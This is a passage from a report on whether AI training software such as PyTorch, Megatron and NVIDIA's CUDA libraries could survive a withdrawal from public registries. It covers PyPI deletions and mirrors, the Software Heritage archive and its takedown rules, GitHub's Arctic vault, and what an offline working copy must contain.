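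The move to caches leaves widely used packages with many copies and rarely used ones with few. PyPI had 736,344 packages and 8.2 million versions in March 2026, according to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026*. The current PyTorch wheel is probably in thousands of caches around the world. An old version of a small build tool with a few dozen users may exist only on PyPI and its full mirrors, which download every new release, according to PyPI Stats. Nobody has published a reliable count of those mirrors. An installation fails if any required package is missing, so the number of copies of PyTorch matters less than the number of copies of its rarest dependency.

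### Deletions, and what mirrors do with them

The owner of a project on PyPI can delete a file, a release or the whole project. In July 2022 the maintainer of atomicwrites, a small package, deleted it to get rid of its "critical" label, without realising that this would also delete all the old releases. The deletion broke pytest, a widely used testing tool, and many other projects until PyPI's administrators restored the package by hand. In June 2024 the owners of PySimpleGUI changed its licence and deleted nearly every earlier release, although users had been downloading the package about 25,000 times a day.

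Woodruff and Challande collected these cases and proposed that owners be allowed to delete only files less than 72 hours old, with an exception for pre-release versions. Nine of the 13 package registries they compared already restricted deletion in some way, and Rust's registry did not let users delete anything. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after discussion made clear that a proposal of this type might be the wrong way to set PyPI's policy.

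PyPI also has two milder measures. An owner can "yank" a faulty release, which leaves the file in place but makes pip skip it unless the user asks for that exact version. Administrators can quarantine a suspicious project, which hides it from the index while they investigate. Hopper counts about 140 quarantines since August 2024.

Deleting a package from PyPI removes its index entry, but its files usually stay at their old addresses on files.pythonhosted.org. Each address contains a hash that nobody could guess, but PyPI publishes a dataset with the path of every file ever uploaded, including deleted ones. Marshall used that dataset to find 150,868 deleted projects and download 678,376 of their files. PyPI told him that it erases files from storage only when someone reports personal data in them, and that deletion achieves little anyway because mirrors keep archiving packages.

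If NVIDIA deleted megatron-core from PyPI, "pip install megatron-core" would fail at once, but the wheels would probably remain available to anyone who had their addresses. Some people have these addresses without knowing it, because the installer uv records them in full in its lock file, a list of the exact packages that a project uses. CERT.at's *Lock the Ghost* (2026) describes how an analyst at Austria's national computer emergency team published a package on PyPI's test server, deleted it, and then installed it from the lock file without an error. He also found that users had downloaded a deleted release of the package umap more than 1,000 times since the start of 2026, mostly through uv. These leftover files protect users against a steward who acts alone, but PyPI's own administrators can erase them.

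Whether a deletion reaches a mirror depends on how the operator has set it up. OpenDev's old configuration for bandersnatch turned on the "delete-packages" option, with a comment that official mirrors should leave it on. A mirror with that setting copies deletions along with uploads. If a court ordered PyPI to remove PyTorch, such a mirror would drop it at the next update, unless the operator noticed in time and stopped the scheduled update. Bandersnatch's current documentation lists deletion under separate commands, so a mirror whose operator doesn't run them will tend to keep what PyPI has removed.

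Some mirrors in China have kept packages that are no longer on PyPI. IntelliRadar, a research project on malicious software, scanned several of these mirrors in 2024 and 2025 and found more than 2,000 malicious packages. In an email that the project published in *RQ5 availability*, the maintainers at Tsinghua University said that most of these packages no longer existed on PyPI but had stayed on the mirror because of the way it synchronised. The same weakness would have kept PyTorch on the mirror if it had been removed from PyPI.

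Caching proxies refresh their copies of PyPI's index pages often, so after a deletion pip would soon find no entry for "torch", even if the wheel were still on the proxy's disk. An administrator could restore access by writing an index page by hand. A company that had planned for this would do so in minutes, but many would first have to work out why their installations were failing. Outside collections of removed packages also exist. The forum thread *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions* discusses one from a service called StableBuild.

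### One small operator

PyPI belongs to the Python Software Foundation (PSF), a non-profit organisation in the United States. In August 2026 it handled about 13 billion requests a day, including file downloads, and sent out about 10 petabytes of packages a day. That data volume was nearly twice the 2025 daily average of about 5 petabytes, calculated from Hopper's total of 1.92 exabytes for the year. The PSF's director of engineering, who published the August figures, was the only person working full time on its infrastructure. One and a half full-time employees covered PyPI's new features, security reports and daily maintenance, and one more answered support requests.

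Donations make this possible. Fastly, an American company that stores copies of popular files on servers around the world, delivers nearly all the traffic for free, and only about one request in seventy reaches the PSF's own systems. Those systems run mostly on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which covers nearly all the bill with credits. AWS has renewed its support every year since 2018, and Fastly signed a five-year agreement in 2024. According to PyPI, losing a sponsor would mean an emergency migration or costs of tens of thousands of dollars a month.

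The registry's reliance on the PSF, AWS and Fastly, all in the United States, would give a government that wanted to unpublish AI software a convenient place to start. If the law allowed it, pressure on any one of them could seriously disrupt the registry.

Mirrors could preserve the packages but could not take over the service. Ten petabytes a day averages about 930 gigabits per second, and a university mirror with a 10-gigabit connection could carry roughly 1% of that. Much of the traffic is waste, because automated test systems download the same packages on every run, and users would adapt if they had to. But in the first weeks after a shutdown, the surviving mirrors would be very slow, and their operators might limit access to their own staff and students.

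### National mirrors under pressure

China has some of the best-known public mirrors, many of them at universities. They give users faster downloads than servers abroad and would keep packages available if those servers became unreachable. However, five of the well-known names led to only two copies of PyPI. According to IntelliRadar, Douban's mirror redirected users to Tencent's, and Beijing Foreign Studies University's redirected them to Tsinghua's. Tsinghua's maintainers said that the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) was sending its users to the Beijing Foreign Studies University mirror, which the Tsinghua team managed.

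USTC once kept its own PyPI mirror. In January 2019, USTC Mirrors announced that it was temporarily removing the mirror because the registry kept growing, disk space was very limited, and users had reported many problems with it.

The staff of another Chinese mirror, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST), describe similar problems in 2026. Two disks in its storage system failed around September. Liu admits in *Mirror Site Disk Recovery* that the maintainers had no proper monitoring and noticed only after updates began to fail and users complained of corrupted files. They needed nearly two weeks to copy the undamaged data. Earlier in the year, the mirror had dropped a collection of Android apps that filled more than 6 TB but had attracted less than 200 GB of traffic in six months. In August it stopped copying the repository of LLVM, the compiler project that both Triton and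 XLA rely on, and began redirecting visitors to GitHub, which won't help them if GitHub removes the repository.

In August 2026 a group of more than 27 Chinese universities and research institutes formally launched a joint service on the country's academic network. The service sends each user to a working mirror nearby, which would have helped HUST's users during the disk failure. But it stores no packages itself, so it cannot supply a package that all its members have dropped.

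In 2019 Tsinghua announced that it would close its public mirror of Anaconda's package registry, for legal rather than technical reasons. Anaconda, an American company whose registry is popular among scientists, did not allow unauthorised mirrors and had not granted permission when Tsinghua's maintainers asked. The maintainers hid the link and stopped updates, then removed the files by the middle of May. USTC later told its users that Anaconda was authorising public mirrors for education and research, and that Tsinghua's was back. Tsinghua's maintainers had closed the mirror only because they were unsure of their legal position, without a court order or any help from their government. That suggests a university might also stop mirroring AI software after a letter from a rights holder, although the open licences of PyTorch and Megatron would give it a good reason to refuse.

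Chinese users lost mirrors of Docker Hub, the main registry for container images, in June 2024. *How to Bypass Dockerhub Mirror Outages with Alternative Registries*, a post on the blog Full-Stack DevOps & Kubernetes, reported that Shanghai Jiao Tong University and USTC would end their mirror services from 6 June. Mirrors run by Tencent, NetEase and Nanjing University also failed the blog's tests, although one at Alibaba still worked. It is unclear who was behind the closures. The forum thread *Can't open website* quotes a GitHub comment from that August saying that, to the writer's knowledge, Docker did not block China, but China's internet filter sometimes blocked Docker. QVQNetwork (2024), a small operator that closed its software mirrors that autumn, cited regulation and compliance requirements inside China. If the Docker Hub mirrors closed for similar reasons, Chinese users lost them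 because of their own country's rules.

At least one of the lost services was never a full copy. The *docker-registry* page from SJTUG, the student group that ran the Shanghai Jiao Tong mirror, describes the service as a reverse proxy of Docker Hub, which means it passed requests on to the original. It made downloads faster but would have been little use if Docker Hub had closed.

A week earlier, on 30 May 2024, Docker Hub had begun refusing connections from Russia without warning. The error message cited US export controls and listed Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and Crimea, but not Russia. Volunteers set up a mirror for developers in the blocked places. Blocked users can get around a national cut-off through such a mirror because Docker Hub still serves the rest of the world, but this would not help after a worldwide withdrawal.

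A country can also lose access to most of the foreign internet at once. Iran's government has cut most international connections several times while domestic sites kept working. During such a shutdown, developers can use only the copies already on servers inside the country, and a cache there can supply only what somebody requested before the shutdown.

### Trusting packages once the registry is gone

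Pip checks each download against a hash listed on the index page, but the operator of a full mirror controls both the index and the files, so they could tamper with a wheel, list its new hash, and pip would accept it. The Linux distribution Debian prevents this by signing its package lists with keys that its users already have, so they can download from any mirror without trusting its owner. PyPI relies mainly on the secure connection to its own servers. It has introduced digital attestations, signed records of who published a file, but users could check these after a PyPI shutdown only if someone had saved them with the packages.

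Criminals have already exploited people's trust in mirrors. IT Brew's *Fake Python infrastructure sends malware to developers* (2024) describes an attack that the security company Checkmarx reported in March 2024. The attackers used deceptive domains and a fake mirror to deliver altered packages. The real PyPI was online at the time, so anybody could have compared the files with the originals. If PyPI were gone, users would be rushing to find unfamiliar mirrors, and fakes would be far more convincing.

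Engineers could check old releases against known hashes, as they can with clones. Many lock files contain such hashes. PyPI's dataset of uploads would be more useful, because each file's path includes its hash. With one saved copy of the dataset, an engineer could verify almost any wheel, whoever supplied it.

Checking hashes would not catch malware that PyPI itself had served. In July 2025, attackers used a fake PyPI login page to steal the login details of four maintainers, then published two malicious releases of the package num2words from a real account, so the releases had correct hashes. In 2025 PyPI dealt with two thirds of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, but a mirror that updates every few minutes can copy a bad package before anyone reports it and, as the mirrors in China showed, may then keep it for years. Anyone restoring PyPI from a mirror would therefore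 also need a list of known malware, such as the public one from the Open Source Security Foundation.

New releases would be a harder problem, because the PSF decides which account owns each name and what that account can do. In July 2026, for instance, PyPI began to reject new files for releases more than 14 days old, so that someone who steals a maintainer's password cannot add malware to an old version. LWN.net's *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days* connects the change to attacks on two popular packages, one of them LiteLLM, which programmers use to send requests to many AI models. A mirror has the packages but not the accounts or passwords, so the operators of a new registry would have to decide again who could publish under each of more than 700,000 names.

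After umap's author deleted the package from PyPI, another user took over the name and uploaded a different file with the same version number. PyPI prevents anyone from reusing an exact file name, but the author had published only source code, so the new owner could upload a wheel, which has a different file name. PyTorch would probably avoid such a hijacking, because its foundation already has its own package server and could announce where to find new releases, if it was still free to publish them. A small build tool whose maintainer stopped answering email years ago would have nobody to make that announcement, and the first person to claim its name on a new registry could send code to everyone who installed it.

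## What do the public archives of source code hold, and can they be made to delete it?

Source archives exist to keep code after the original has gone, whereas some mirrors of PyPI delete whatever PyPI deletes, and a cache holds only what somebody has already requested. The largest source archive is Software Heritage, a non-profit project. Inria, France's national research institute for computing, started it in 2015 and runs it in partnership with UNESCO. Its team of about 20 people is trying to collect all publicly available source code, so the archive includes obscure build tools as well as PyTorch.

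### How Software Heritage copies code

*Software Heritage* (Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a process in which programs called listers go through GitHub, GitLab, PyPI, Debian and other sites and record the address of every repository or package they find. A scheduler decides which addresses to visit next. At each address, a loader written for that type of source downloads the code with its history and converts it to a common format.

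The format keeps git's system of hashes and adds a snapshot, which records what each branch and release of the project pointed to at the time of the visit. When a loader finds a file that the archive already holds, it stores only a link. An unmodified fork of PyTorch therefore takes up almost no extra space, and the whole archive forms a single graph with about 50 billion objects and a trillion links.

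Zacchiroli, who co-founded the project, follows a tiny repository called helloworld through three visits on 9 February 2018. At 12:38 the loader stored its files, three commits and one release under a snapshot whose hash begins with 0861db5e. At 13:29 nothing had changed, so the archive recorded only the time of the visit and the same snapshot hash. By 15:52 the repository had a new commit that moved the source code into another folder. The archive stored that commit and the new folder listings under a second snapshot and linked them to the files it already had.

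A steward cannot erase code from the archive by rewriting a repository's history, because the archive keeps old snapshots. Researchers at Télécom Paris compared the archive's successive visits to public repositories and found over 8.7 million destructive changes in more than 1.2 million of them, according to Software Heritage's *Activity Report 2025* (2025). Some developers had removed passwords from old commits and others had changed the licence, but the archive still held the earlier versions.

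By the end of 2025 the archive held over 27 billion unique source files from 421 million projects, and Software Heritage (2026) gave the total as 28 billion files in March. (The figure in the director's letter in the activity report is 56 billion, which doesn't match any of the others.) Zacchiroli put the compressed files at about 2 PB in February. In a talk in May, the project's director gave a figure of about 3 PB without explaining the difference (Di Cosmo, 2026, in *From Dependence to Resilience*). Even 2 PB is nearly fifty times the size of PyPI's live files, so few organisations can afford a full copy.

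### Getting a vanished project back

Every object in the archive has a SoftWare Hash IDentifier, or SWHID, a format that became the international standard ISO/IEC 18670 in April 2025. It consists of the letters "swh", the version of the scheme, a code for the type of object, and a hash. For files, folders and commits, the hash is the one git computes. For example, git gives a file containing only "hello" and a line break a hash that begins with ce01362, so the file's SWHID begins with swh:1:cnt:ce01362. An engineer who finds the hash of a Megatron commit in an old build file can put "swh:1:rev:" in front of it and look it up without knowing where the repository used to be. They can also use the hash to check the download.

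The programmer Simon Willison used the Software Heritage archive to recover sqlite-s3vfs, a small British government software library. *Downloading archived Git repositories from archive.softwareheritage.org* describes how he found the repository's page in the archive, copied the identifier (SWHID) of its snapshot and sent it to the archive's download service. The service assembles a git bundle, a single file containing the repository and its history, which "git clone" can turn back into an ordinary repository.

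Since 2019, Guix, a package manager that can build software from source, has automatically fetched a program's source code from Software Heritage if the original address fails. Di Cosmo wants to extend this to PyPI, npm and other registries, but for now a user of pip would have to find and build the code by hand.

GitHub's *Persistence of public repositories* explains that GitHub opens public repositories to Software Heritage by default. PyTorch, JAX, Megatron and DeepSpeed are all public on GitHub, so the archive should hold all four. The archive displays the date of its last visit to each address, and later commits could be missing after a deletion. If the archive had last visited Megatron a week before NVIDIA deleted it, the archive would lack that week's commits unless it had also visited an up-to-date fork. Anybody who expects a withdrawal can reduce the gap by requesting a visit through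 "Save Code Now".

Someone restoring PyTorch from Software Heritage would have to build it and its submodules from source, because the archive does not hold a working installation. Its loader for PyPI collects source packages but not wheels. The archive also has no container images or copies of closed libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN, and it skips very large files. It treats each submodule as a separate project with its own history, so the exact version PyTorch needs is likely to be there. In 2025 Software Heritage began to collect information about issues and code reviews, so some of the discussion around the code may survive too.

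### Mirrors in four countries

Software Heritage has kept three copies of its data since its early days, but its own staff controlled all of them, and a software bug could have destroyed all three. Zacchiroli told Martinelli in *Beyond backup* that the project therefore wanted independent mirrors that its own staff could not destroy or tamper with. The project also encourages mirror operators to use different storage technology, so that one fault is less likely to affect every copy.

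In February, Software Heritage (2026) listed two working mirrors, in Italy and Greece, and two more in preparation, in Germany and Spain. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia is paying for the German mirror, and IMDEA Software (2026) announced the agreement for the Spanish one in January.

| Country | Operator | Status in February 2026 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | ENEA, a national research agency | Open since December 2023 | Full copy |
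| Greece | GRNET, a public technology company | Open since September 2025 | Full copy, over 20 billion files at first synchronisation |
| Germany | University of Duisburg-Essen | Finishing installation | Full copy planned |
| Spain | IMDEA Software, a research institute in Madrid | Agreement signed | Full copy planned |

A working mirror usually lags behind the main archive by less than a few hours, although Software Heritage's *Mirror Network* does not guarantee this. The mirrors are read-only, and when someone asks one to save new code, it redirects the request to the main archive. If the main archive closed, the mirrors would still have the code they had already copied, but they would need new software and staff to collect more.

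Running a mirror takes a long commitment. According to Software Heritage (2025), GRNET needed 12 months to copy the files, and it set aside 1.5 PB of storage plus a 50 TB database. It has agreed to support the mirror for three years from May 2025 and is looking for other funding.

### Film in the Arctic

GitHub has its own archive, the Arctic Code Vault, in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian islands of Svalbard. On 2 February 2020 it took a snapshot of every active public repository, and the Norwegian company Piql wrote the 21 TB of data onto 186 reels of film designed to last 1,000 years. According to GitHub's *The Arctic Code Vault starts production* (2020), a repository qualified if it had any commits after 13 November 2019, or at least one star (a user's bookmark) and a commit in the previous year, or at least 250 stars.

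PyTorch, JAX and Megatron were public and active by the time of the snapshot, so they qualified. DeepSpeed almost certainly missed it, because Microsoft only announced the project on 10 February 2020, eight days after the snapshot.

The film contains only the latest state of each repository's main branch, without the history. PyTorch needs a particular commit of each submodule, which the film may lack because it holds only the version that was current on 2 February. The code also predates NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips and FSDP, PyTorch's own method of dividing a model fully across chips. The film would help someone study how frameworks worked in 2020, but almost any clone from recent years would be more useful for training.

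To read a project back, somebody would first need access to the mine and GitHub's cooperation. They would look up the project in the index, find its reel, and photograph the right frames. Each frame has 8.8 million pixels, according to *GitHub Shares Plan For "Arctic Code Vault" to Preserve Open Source Software* (Price, 2019). Most of the data is stored as compressed QR codes, so they would then decode and decompress the images before unpacking the repository. An average reel holds about 113 GB. Every reel begins with a guide, in five languages, that a person can read without a computer. In 2022 GitHub added a collection of works on computing and copies of Wikipedia and Stack Overflow.

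GitHub can delete a repository from its website with a command, but not from the film. It could still refuse access to the reels or have them destroyed, so the same company controls both the vault and the site it backs up.

### The Internet Archive and Debian

The Internet Archive, an American non-profit, saves web pages in its Wayback Machine and works with GitHub on the same preservation programme. Price, quoting VentureBeat, reported in 2019 that the Wayback Machine held snapshots of repositories. A saved page can keep code readable after a takedown, as happened with the leaked source of Claude Code, but saved pages may lack some of the files and most of the history. Like GitHub, the Internet Archive is subject to US law.

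Debian runs a snapshot service with dated copies of its packages, both source code and compiled programs, going back to 2005. One index on Debian's servers lists PyTorch 1.7.1 as a 12 MB source file and as compiled packages for several types of processor. But Debian accepts only free software in its main collection, so its standard PyTorch packages leave out NVIDIA's closed libraries and run on ordinary processors. They would be enough for coursework, but not for training a large model.

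### Who could make Software Heritage delete code

Software Heritage describes its archive as permanent but has no permanent funding. The Inria Foundation hosts the project and 25 sponsors support it. In 2025, Software Heritage set up an advisory board to look for a suitable legal form and sustainable funding. Inria, a French government institution, is legally responsible for the archive, so French law applies.

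Under that law, Software Heritage avoids liability for infringing code if it removes the code promptly after learning of it. Its *Content policy* requires a complainant to identify themselves, give the exact location of the code, explain the legal grounds, and show that they contacted the author or were unable to. French law has no equivalent of the American counter notice, so a developer whose code is removed from the archive lacks a protection they would have on GitHub.

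In practice the archive's staff provide some of that protection, since they check the original licence before they approve a removal. Software Heritage's *Archive content policy* counts it as an abuse, for example, when an owner switches a program from an open licence to a closed one and then asks the archive to remove the open version. NVIDIA would be making that request if it relicensed Megatron and tried to recall the old code. But the policy deals with private complaints. If a French court ordered Inria to remove training libraries, or parliament banned their distribution, an open licence would not be enough reason for Inria to refuse.

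Removing the code would still take some work. The removal program starts from the addresses named in the request, lists every object it can reach from them, and deletes only those that nothing else in the archive refers to, as Software Heritage's *Using swh-alter* explains. If an order named only NVIDIA's Megatron repository, most of the code would remain, because the archived forks contain the same commits. But the archive's graph makes those forks easy to find. Staff could trace a Megatron commit to every address where a loader had seen it, and then remove them all.

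Staff also copy the objects into an encrypted file before deleting them, and Software Heritage's *Recovery bundles* describes how the system splits the key into shares. They could therefore restore the code if it was removed by mistake or if an appeal succeeded, unless the court had ordered them to destroy the encrypted file too.

Code removed from Software Heritage's main archive is not automatically removed from its mirrors. Software Heritage's policy *Takedown notices on mirrors* says that a mirror's operator should hide the code as soon as possible, review the reasons for removal under its own country's law, and then either delete the code or make it visible again. The tools for this did not exist when Software Heritage wrote the policy, so it planned to notify operators by email. The policy gives youtube-dl as an example of code that GitHub had deleted but Software Heritage would have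 kept.

It is hard to judge how the policy works in practice because there is no well-known public list of completed removals. In its planning note *Document takedown request processing workflow*, the Software Heritage team expected "more takedown requests" and accepted a duty to be open about its response. An outsider could identify some removals by comparing the datasets the project periodically publishes, since a removed repository would be missing from the later one.

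Di Cosmo presents the archive as a defence against dependence on American companies. He says that about three quarters of public software is on GitHub, and that Europe "would stop" if GitHub or PyPI disappeared. Zacchiroli has also asked what would happen if the United States cut off access to GitHub. The archive is a strong safeguard against that, because an American order would not bind Inria, ENEA or GRNET. But the separation is incomplete, since Software Heritage stores some data outside Europe, according to its policy, and distributes its public datasets through Amazon.

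The archive offers much less protection if European governments want the code deleted. Inria and all four current and planned mirror operators are in the European Union, and most of them are public bodies or depend on public money. France acting alone could empty the main archive, but that would leave the Italian and Greek copies online. An EU regulation could apply to all of these organizations at once, and they would be easier to find than almost any other holders of the code because they publish their names and addresses.

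Copies of the research datasets would be harder to delete. Software Heritage and two Italian universities have compressed the archive's source code in five major languages from 78 TB to 3 TB, which fits on one hard disk. The languages include C++ and Python, which make up most of PyTorch. In its *Ethical Charter for using the archive data*, Software Heritage asks researchers not to redistribute large parts of the archive. This protects people whose personal details appear in the code, but it also limits the number of independent copies. If code were deleted from the archive, a laboratory that already had the dataset would keep its copy unless someone ordered the laboratory to delete it too.

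## What must an offline copy contain, and how long would it keep working?

An engineer could rebuild PyTorch from the source code in Software Heritage, but saving a working installation while the registries are still online is far easier. The saved copy must include everything the installation would otherwise download, from the operating system to small, little-known Python packages, and all of it fits on a memory stick.

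### The parts and their sizes

Suppose a laboratory wants to preserve the software for a server with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, Intel or AMD processors and Python 3.12. The dependency list of PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026), released on 28 October, contains seven general Python packages, Triton and more than a dozen NVIDIA components. It specifies an exact version for most of the NVIDIA components. For example, it requires cuDNN 9.26.0.51, and pip will stop with an error if the laboratory has saved only an older version.

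The command "pip download torch" saves PyTorch's wheel and the wheels of all its dependencies in a folder. The laboratory carries the folder to the disconnected server, where pip can install from it with an option that makes pip ignore the registry. Megatron-Core and DeepSpeed add little to the copy's size, because they consist mostly of source code. But DeepSpeed compiles some of its GPU code on the user's machine, so the laboratory also needs the complete CUDA Toolkit, which includes NVIDIA's compiler. It also needs installers for Linux and NVIDIA's driver.

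PyTorch's wheel for this server is 539.2 MB, and PyPI's *triton 3.9.0* lists the Triton wheel at 285.7 MB. The sizes below for cuDNN, cuBLAS and NCCL also come from PyPI, and the other sizes are round estimates.

| Part | Size | Is the source code public? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.15.0 | 539.2 MB | Yes |
| Triton 3.9.0 | 285.7 MB | Yes, except for some NVIDIA tools inside it |
| cuDNN 9.25.1.1 | 503.9 MB | No |
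| cuBLAS 13.4.1.1 | 404.9 MB | No |
| NCCL 2.30.4 | 212.9 MB | Yes |
| Other CUDA libraries | about 1 GB | Mostly not |
| Megatron-Core, DeepSpeed and small Python packages | about 0.1 GB | Yes |
| CUDA Toolkit | about 4 GB | Mostly not |
| NVIDIA driver and firmware | about 0.4 GB | Partly |
| Ubuntu Linux | about 3 GB | Yes, nearly all |
| **Total** | **about 10.5 GB** | |

The cuDNN and NCCL wheels in the table are slightly older than the ones PyTorch 2.15.0 requires, but their sizes should be close.

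NVIDIA's ready-made container image provides a check on this sum. NVIDIA's *PyTorch Production Branch 6* was 10.02 GB compressed in October 2026. NVIDIA's PyTorch images contain most of a Linux system and the CUDA libraries, so NVIDIA tells users that they need not install the CUDA Toolkit. The images also include PyTorch's complete source code, according to NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.06*. The July image also included TorchTitan, the training library from the JUPITER experiment, according to the build log in NVIDIA's *PyTorch* (2026). An image lacks only the kernel and the driver. Adding 3.4 GB for the Linux and driver installers would bring the laboratory's copy to about 13.4 GB.

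A 4 TB consumer disk could hold nearly 300 such copies. A full mirror of PyPI, at 41.8 TB, is about 3,000 times as large as one copy. Most of the difference is packages the laboratory doesn't need, and much of the rest is old versions and builds for other machines. The 28 wheels of PyTorch 2.15.0 total 9.0 GB, although each user needs only one. In *PyPI Mirror*, Posit, which sells software for mirroring packages, recommends at least 500 GB for organisations that use deep learning packages, but that figure is for a server whose users may ask for any version.

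A cluster of many servers needs a few more gigabytes for network drivers, a job scheduler and a shared file system. The laboratory should also save the source code of the whole stack. This takes little space. For example, one release archive of PyTorch's source is 348.8 MB.

An offline copy can fail because programs often download files while they run, without the user noticing. Size is rarely the problem. A training script may fetch its tokeniser, the file that defines how to split text into tokens, from Hugging Face each time it starts on a new machine. Triton's build script downloads a prebuilt copy of the LLVM compiler. The only dependable test is to disconnect a clean server from the network, install everything from the disk and run a short training job. A laboratory that only saved the files might not discover that a 2 MB package was missing until after a withdrawal, when it could no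 longer download it.

### Who already has such copies

Some organisations routinely keep a working copy offline. Defence and intelligence agencies run classified networks with no connection to the internet, and some manufacturers and banks isolate their most sensitive systems in the same way. Staff bring in software on disks or through a one-way link. NVIDIA offers some of these customers a "Government Ready" version of its PyTorch image, whose settings follow the US military's security guidelines.

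Universities keep copies for convenience. The University of Florida's computing centre downloaded NVIDIA's container and offers it to users as a module to which nobody can add packages, according to the university's *PyTorch* page. The centre's cluster is online, but its copy of the container would keep working if NVIDIA's catalogue closed.

Copies also exist on public servers outside the United States. The listing *docker.io/pytorch/pytorch:2.11.0-cuda13.0-cudnn9-runtime linux/amd64* describes a third party's copy of the official PyTorch 2.11 image on Huawei's cloud in China. The copy's hash matches the original's on Docker Hub. The image includes NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

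Nobody has counted the private copies, but any cluster that trains models has a working installation on its disks. Many also store a container image, because downloading 10 GB to each of a thousand servers would be slow. To eliminate the software, a government would have to find and erase these copies too.

### The parts that NVIDIA distributes only in compiled form

NVIDIA keeps the source code of cuBLAS, cuDNN, several smaller mathematical libraries, most of its compiler tools, the firmware and part of the driver secret. Its PyPI pages for cuDNN and cuBLAS offer no source packages, but neither does its page for NCCL, whose source is public, so a missing source package on PyPI does not show that a library is closed.

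Even the open compilers depend on closed code. Triton turns a programmer's code into PTX, a kind of assembly language for NVIDIA chips, and then uses an NVIDIA program called ptxas to translate the PTX into machine instructions. XLA also relies on ptxas. Triton's wheels include a copy of ptxas, but a laboratory that saved only the source code of Triton and XLA could not finish compiling for an NVIDIA chip.

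*nvidia-cublas*, an entry in the software directory depscope, lists cuBLAS's licence as proprietary. NVIDIA's licence agreement for CUDA lets developers distribute cuBLAS and certain other libraries inside their own applications, but not as a stand-alone collection. That permission covers PyTorch's images more clearly than it would a public archive of CUDA libraries. The agreement also forbids reverse engineering. Recent versions let NVIDIA terminate the agreement if it decides to stop providing CUDA in a country, and the user must then destroy all copies. A university would probably comply, but a government that had decided to keep training models would not.

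In practice the closed files are easy to get. Anyone can download cuBLAS archives of 762 to 906 MB from NVIDIA's public directory, *Index of /compute/cublas/redist/libcublas/linux-x86_64*. NVIDIA could delete the directory at any time, but the wheels in mirrors and caches around the world would matter more than its own servers.

NVIDIA can't remotely disable a copy of cuBLAS that is already on a disk, because the library doesn't check a licence or contact the company before it multiplies matrices. NVIDIA's software for sharing one chip among several virtual machines does check a licence server, and it slows down if it can't find one. But large training runs normally use whole chips, so they don't need that software.

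NVIDIA can withhold whatever it has not yet delivered. Its Production Branch customers get monthly security patches for nine months and must then move to the next branch, which only subscribers can download. A customer without a subscription would keep the old image but get no more patches. NVIDIA could also refuse to supply new drivers, engineers' help with a failing cluster, or replacement parts. Losing the supply of parts would hurt most over time, because a laboratory cannot copy a circuit board as it can a file.

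AMD publishes the source of nearly all of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, including the mathematical libraries, the compiler and the kernel driver, but not the firmware. If AMD withdrew its support, a skilled team could therefore go on repairing the libraries, which no outside team can do with Nvidia's cuBLAS. AMD also maintains its own package servers. Its *Links for triton*, for example, lists development builds of Triton for Python 3.11 on Linux, with a commit hash in each file name.

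Huawei's Ascend chips need CANN, a set of compilers and libraries that was closed-source for years. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source. The software is legally based in China, so an American order would not apply to it, but a restraint regime that China had joined could.

Access to Google's TPUs is the hardest to preserve. JAX and XLA are open, but they reach the chip through a closed library called libtpu. A laboratory can copy libtpu in a minute, but it usually can't keep the chips, because Google rents most of them out through its own cloud and could end a customer's access without withdrawing any software.

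### Why stored software stops working

Stored files stay intact if someone checks their hashes and replaces failing disks. The software stops working when something it depends on is missing or has changed.

Old releases are often easier to find than the environment they need, so an offline copy may lack a part that nobody thought to save. The *pytorch* page on conda-forge, a volunteer-run collection of scientific packages, offers releases from 1.6.0, which dates from 2020, to 2.12.1. In March 2025 PyPI still listed a PyTorch 1.0.0 wheel for Python 2.7 that was more than six years old, but pip skipped it because the machine had a newer Python, according to a log from piwheels (2025). An offline copy of that wheel would need to include a Python 2.7 interpreter to be usable on such a machine.

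Changes to interfaces can stop old and new software from working together. Compiled packages rely on details of how Python arranges data in memory, and Fedora (2026), a Linux distribution, had to rebuild its Triton package in July because a test version of Python 3.15 had changed some of those details. Two packages can also require different versions of the same library. A user in the forum thread *Missing Linux x86-64 Large wheels (cuda bundled)* could not install PyTorch 2.2.1 alongside TensorFlow 2.15, because PyTorch required version 12.1.105 of an NVIDIA library and TensorFlow required 12.2.140. Both versions existed, but one environment could hold only one.

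Each release of the CUDA Toolkit needs a minimum version of the NVIDIA driver, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.1 Update 2*. Newer drivers can run programs built with older toolkits, so updating the driver is usually safe. An older driver generally works too, if it comes from the same major version. All CUDA 13 releases can run on Linux drivers from the 580 series onwards, although some new features need a later driver. Drivers from the CUDA 12 period normally can't run CUDA 13 programs, but NVIDIA offers a compatibility package that lets them do so on data-centre chips, and its container images include that package.

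PyTorch 2.11 moved its default wheels from CUDA 12 to CUDA 13, and the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0* warned of errors on machines that had only CUDA 12 drivers. An offline copy should therefore include matching versions of the driver, the CUDA toolkit and PyTorch, along with a Linux kernel that the driver supports.

### Blackwell and Volta

Even an intact copy of the software can fail to run on new chips. A PyTorch wheel contains machine instructions for particular generations of NVIDIA chips, numbered 9.0 for Hopper and 10.0 and 12.0 for versions of Blackwell. When a program starts a calculation, the driver looks in the wheel for code that suits the chip. If there is none, it looks for PTX, which it can translate for chips newer than the wheel. If the wheel contains neither, the program stops.

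NVIDIA began selling its Blackwell graphics cards for consumers in January 2025, but PyTorch's stable release didn't support them until April, when PyTorch 2.7.0 added support with CUDA 12.8. Early buyers had to wait about three months or use unfinished test builds. After that release, a user in the forum thread *RTX 5050 (sm_120) Support Timeline* still got the error "no kernel image is available for execution on the device". Their system had CUDA 12.4, which predates Blackwell. They had fallen back on the CPU, which worked but was much slower. The reply pointed them to the CUDA 12.8 version.

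A laboratory with an offline copy from 2024 and no access to the April release could not have used its new Blackwell chips until somebody supplied a suitable toolkit and rebuilt PyTorch.

PyTorch's developers also remove code for old chips. According to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*, they could not update cuDNN, a closed-source NVIDIA library, while still supporting the Volta generation of chips from 2017, because NVIDIA had dropped Volta from newer versions. PyTorch kept a separate CUDA 12.6 build for older chips until version 2.14.

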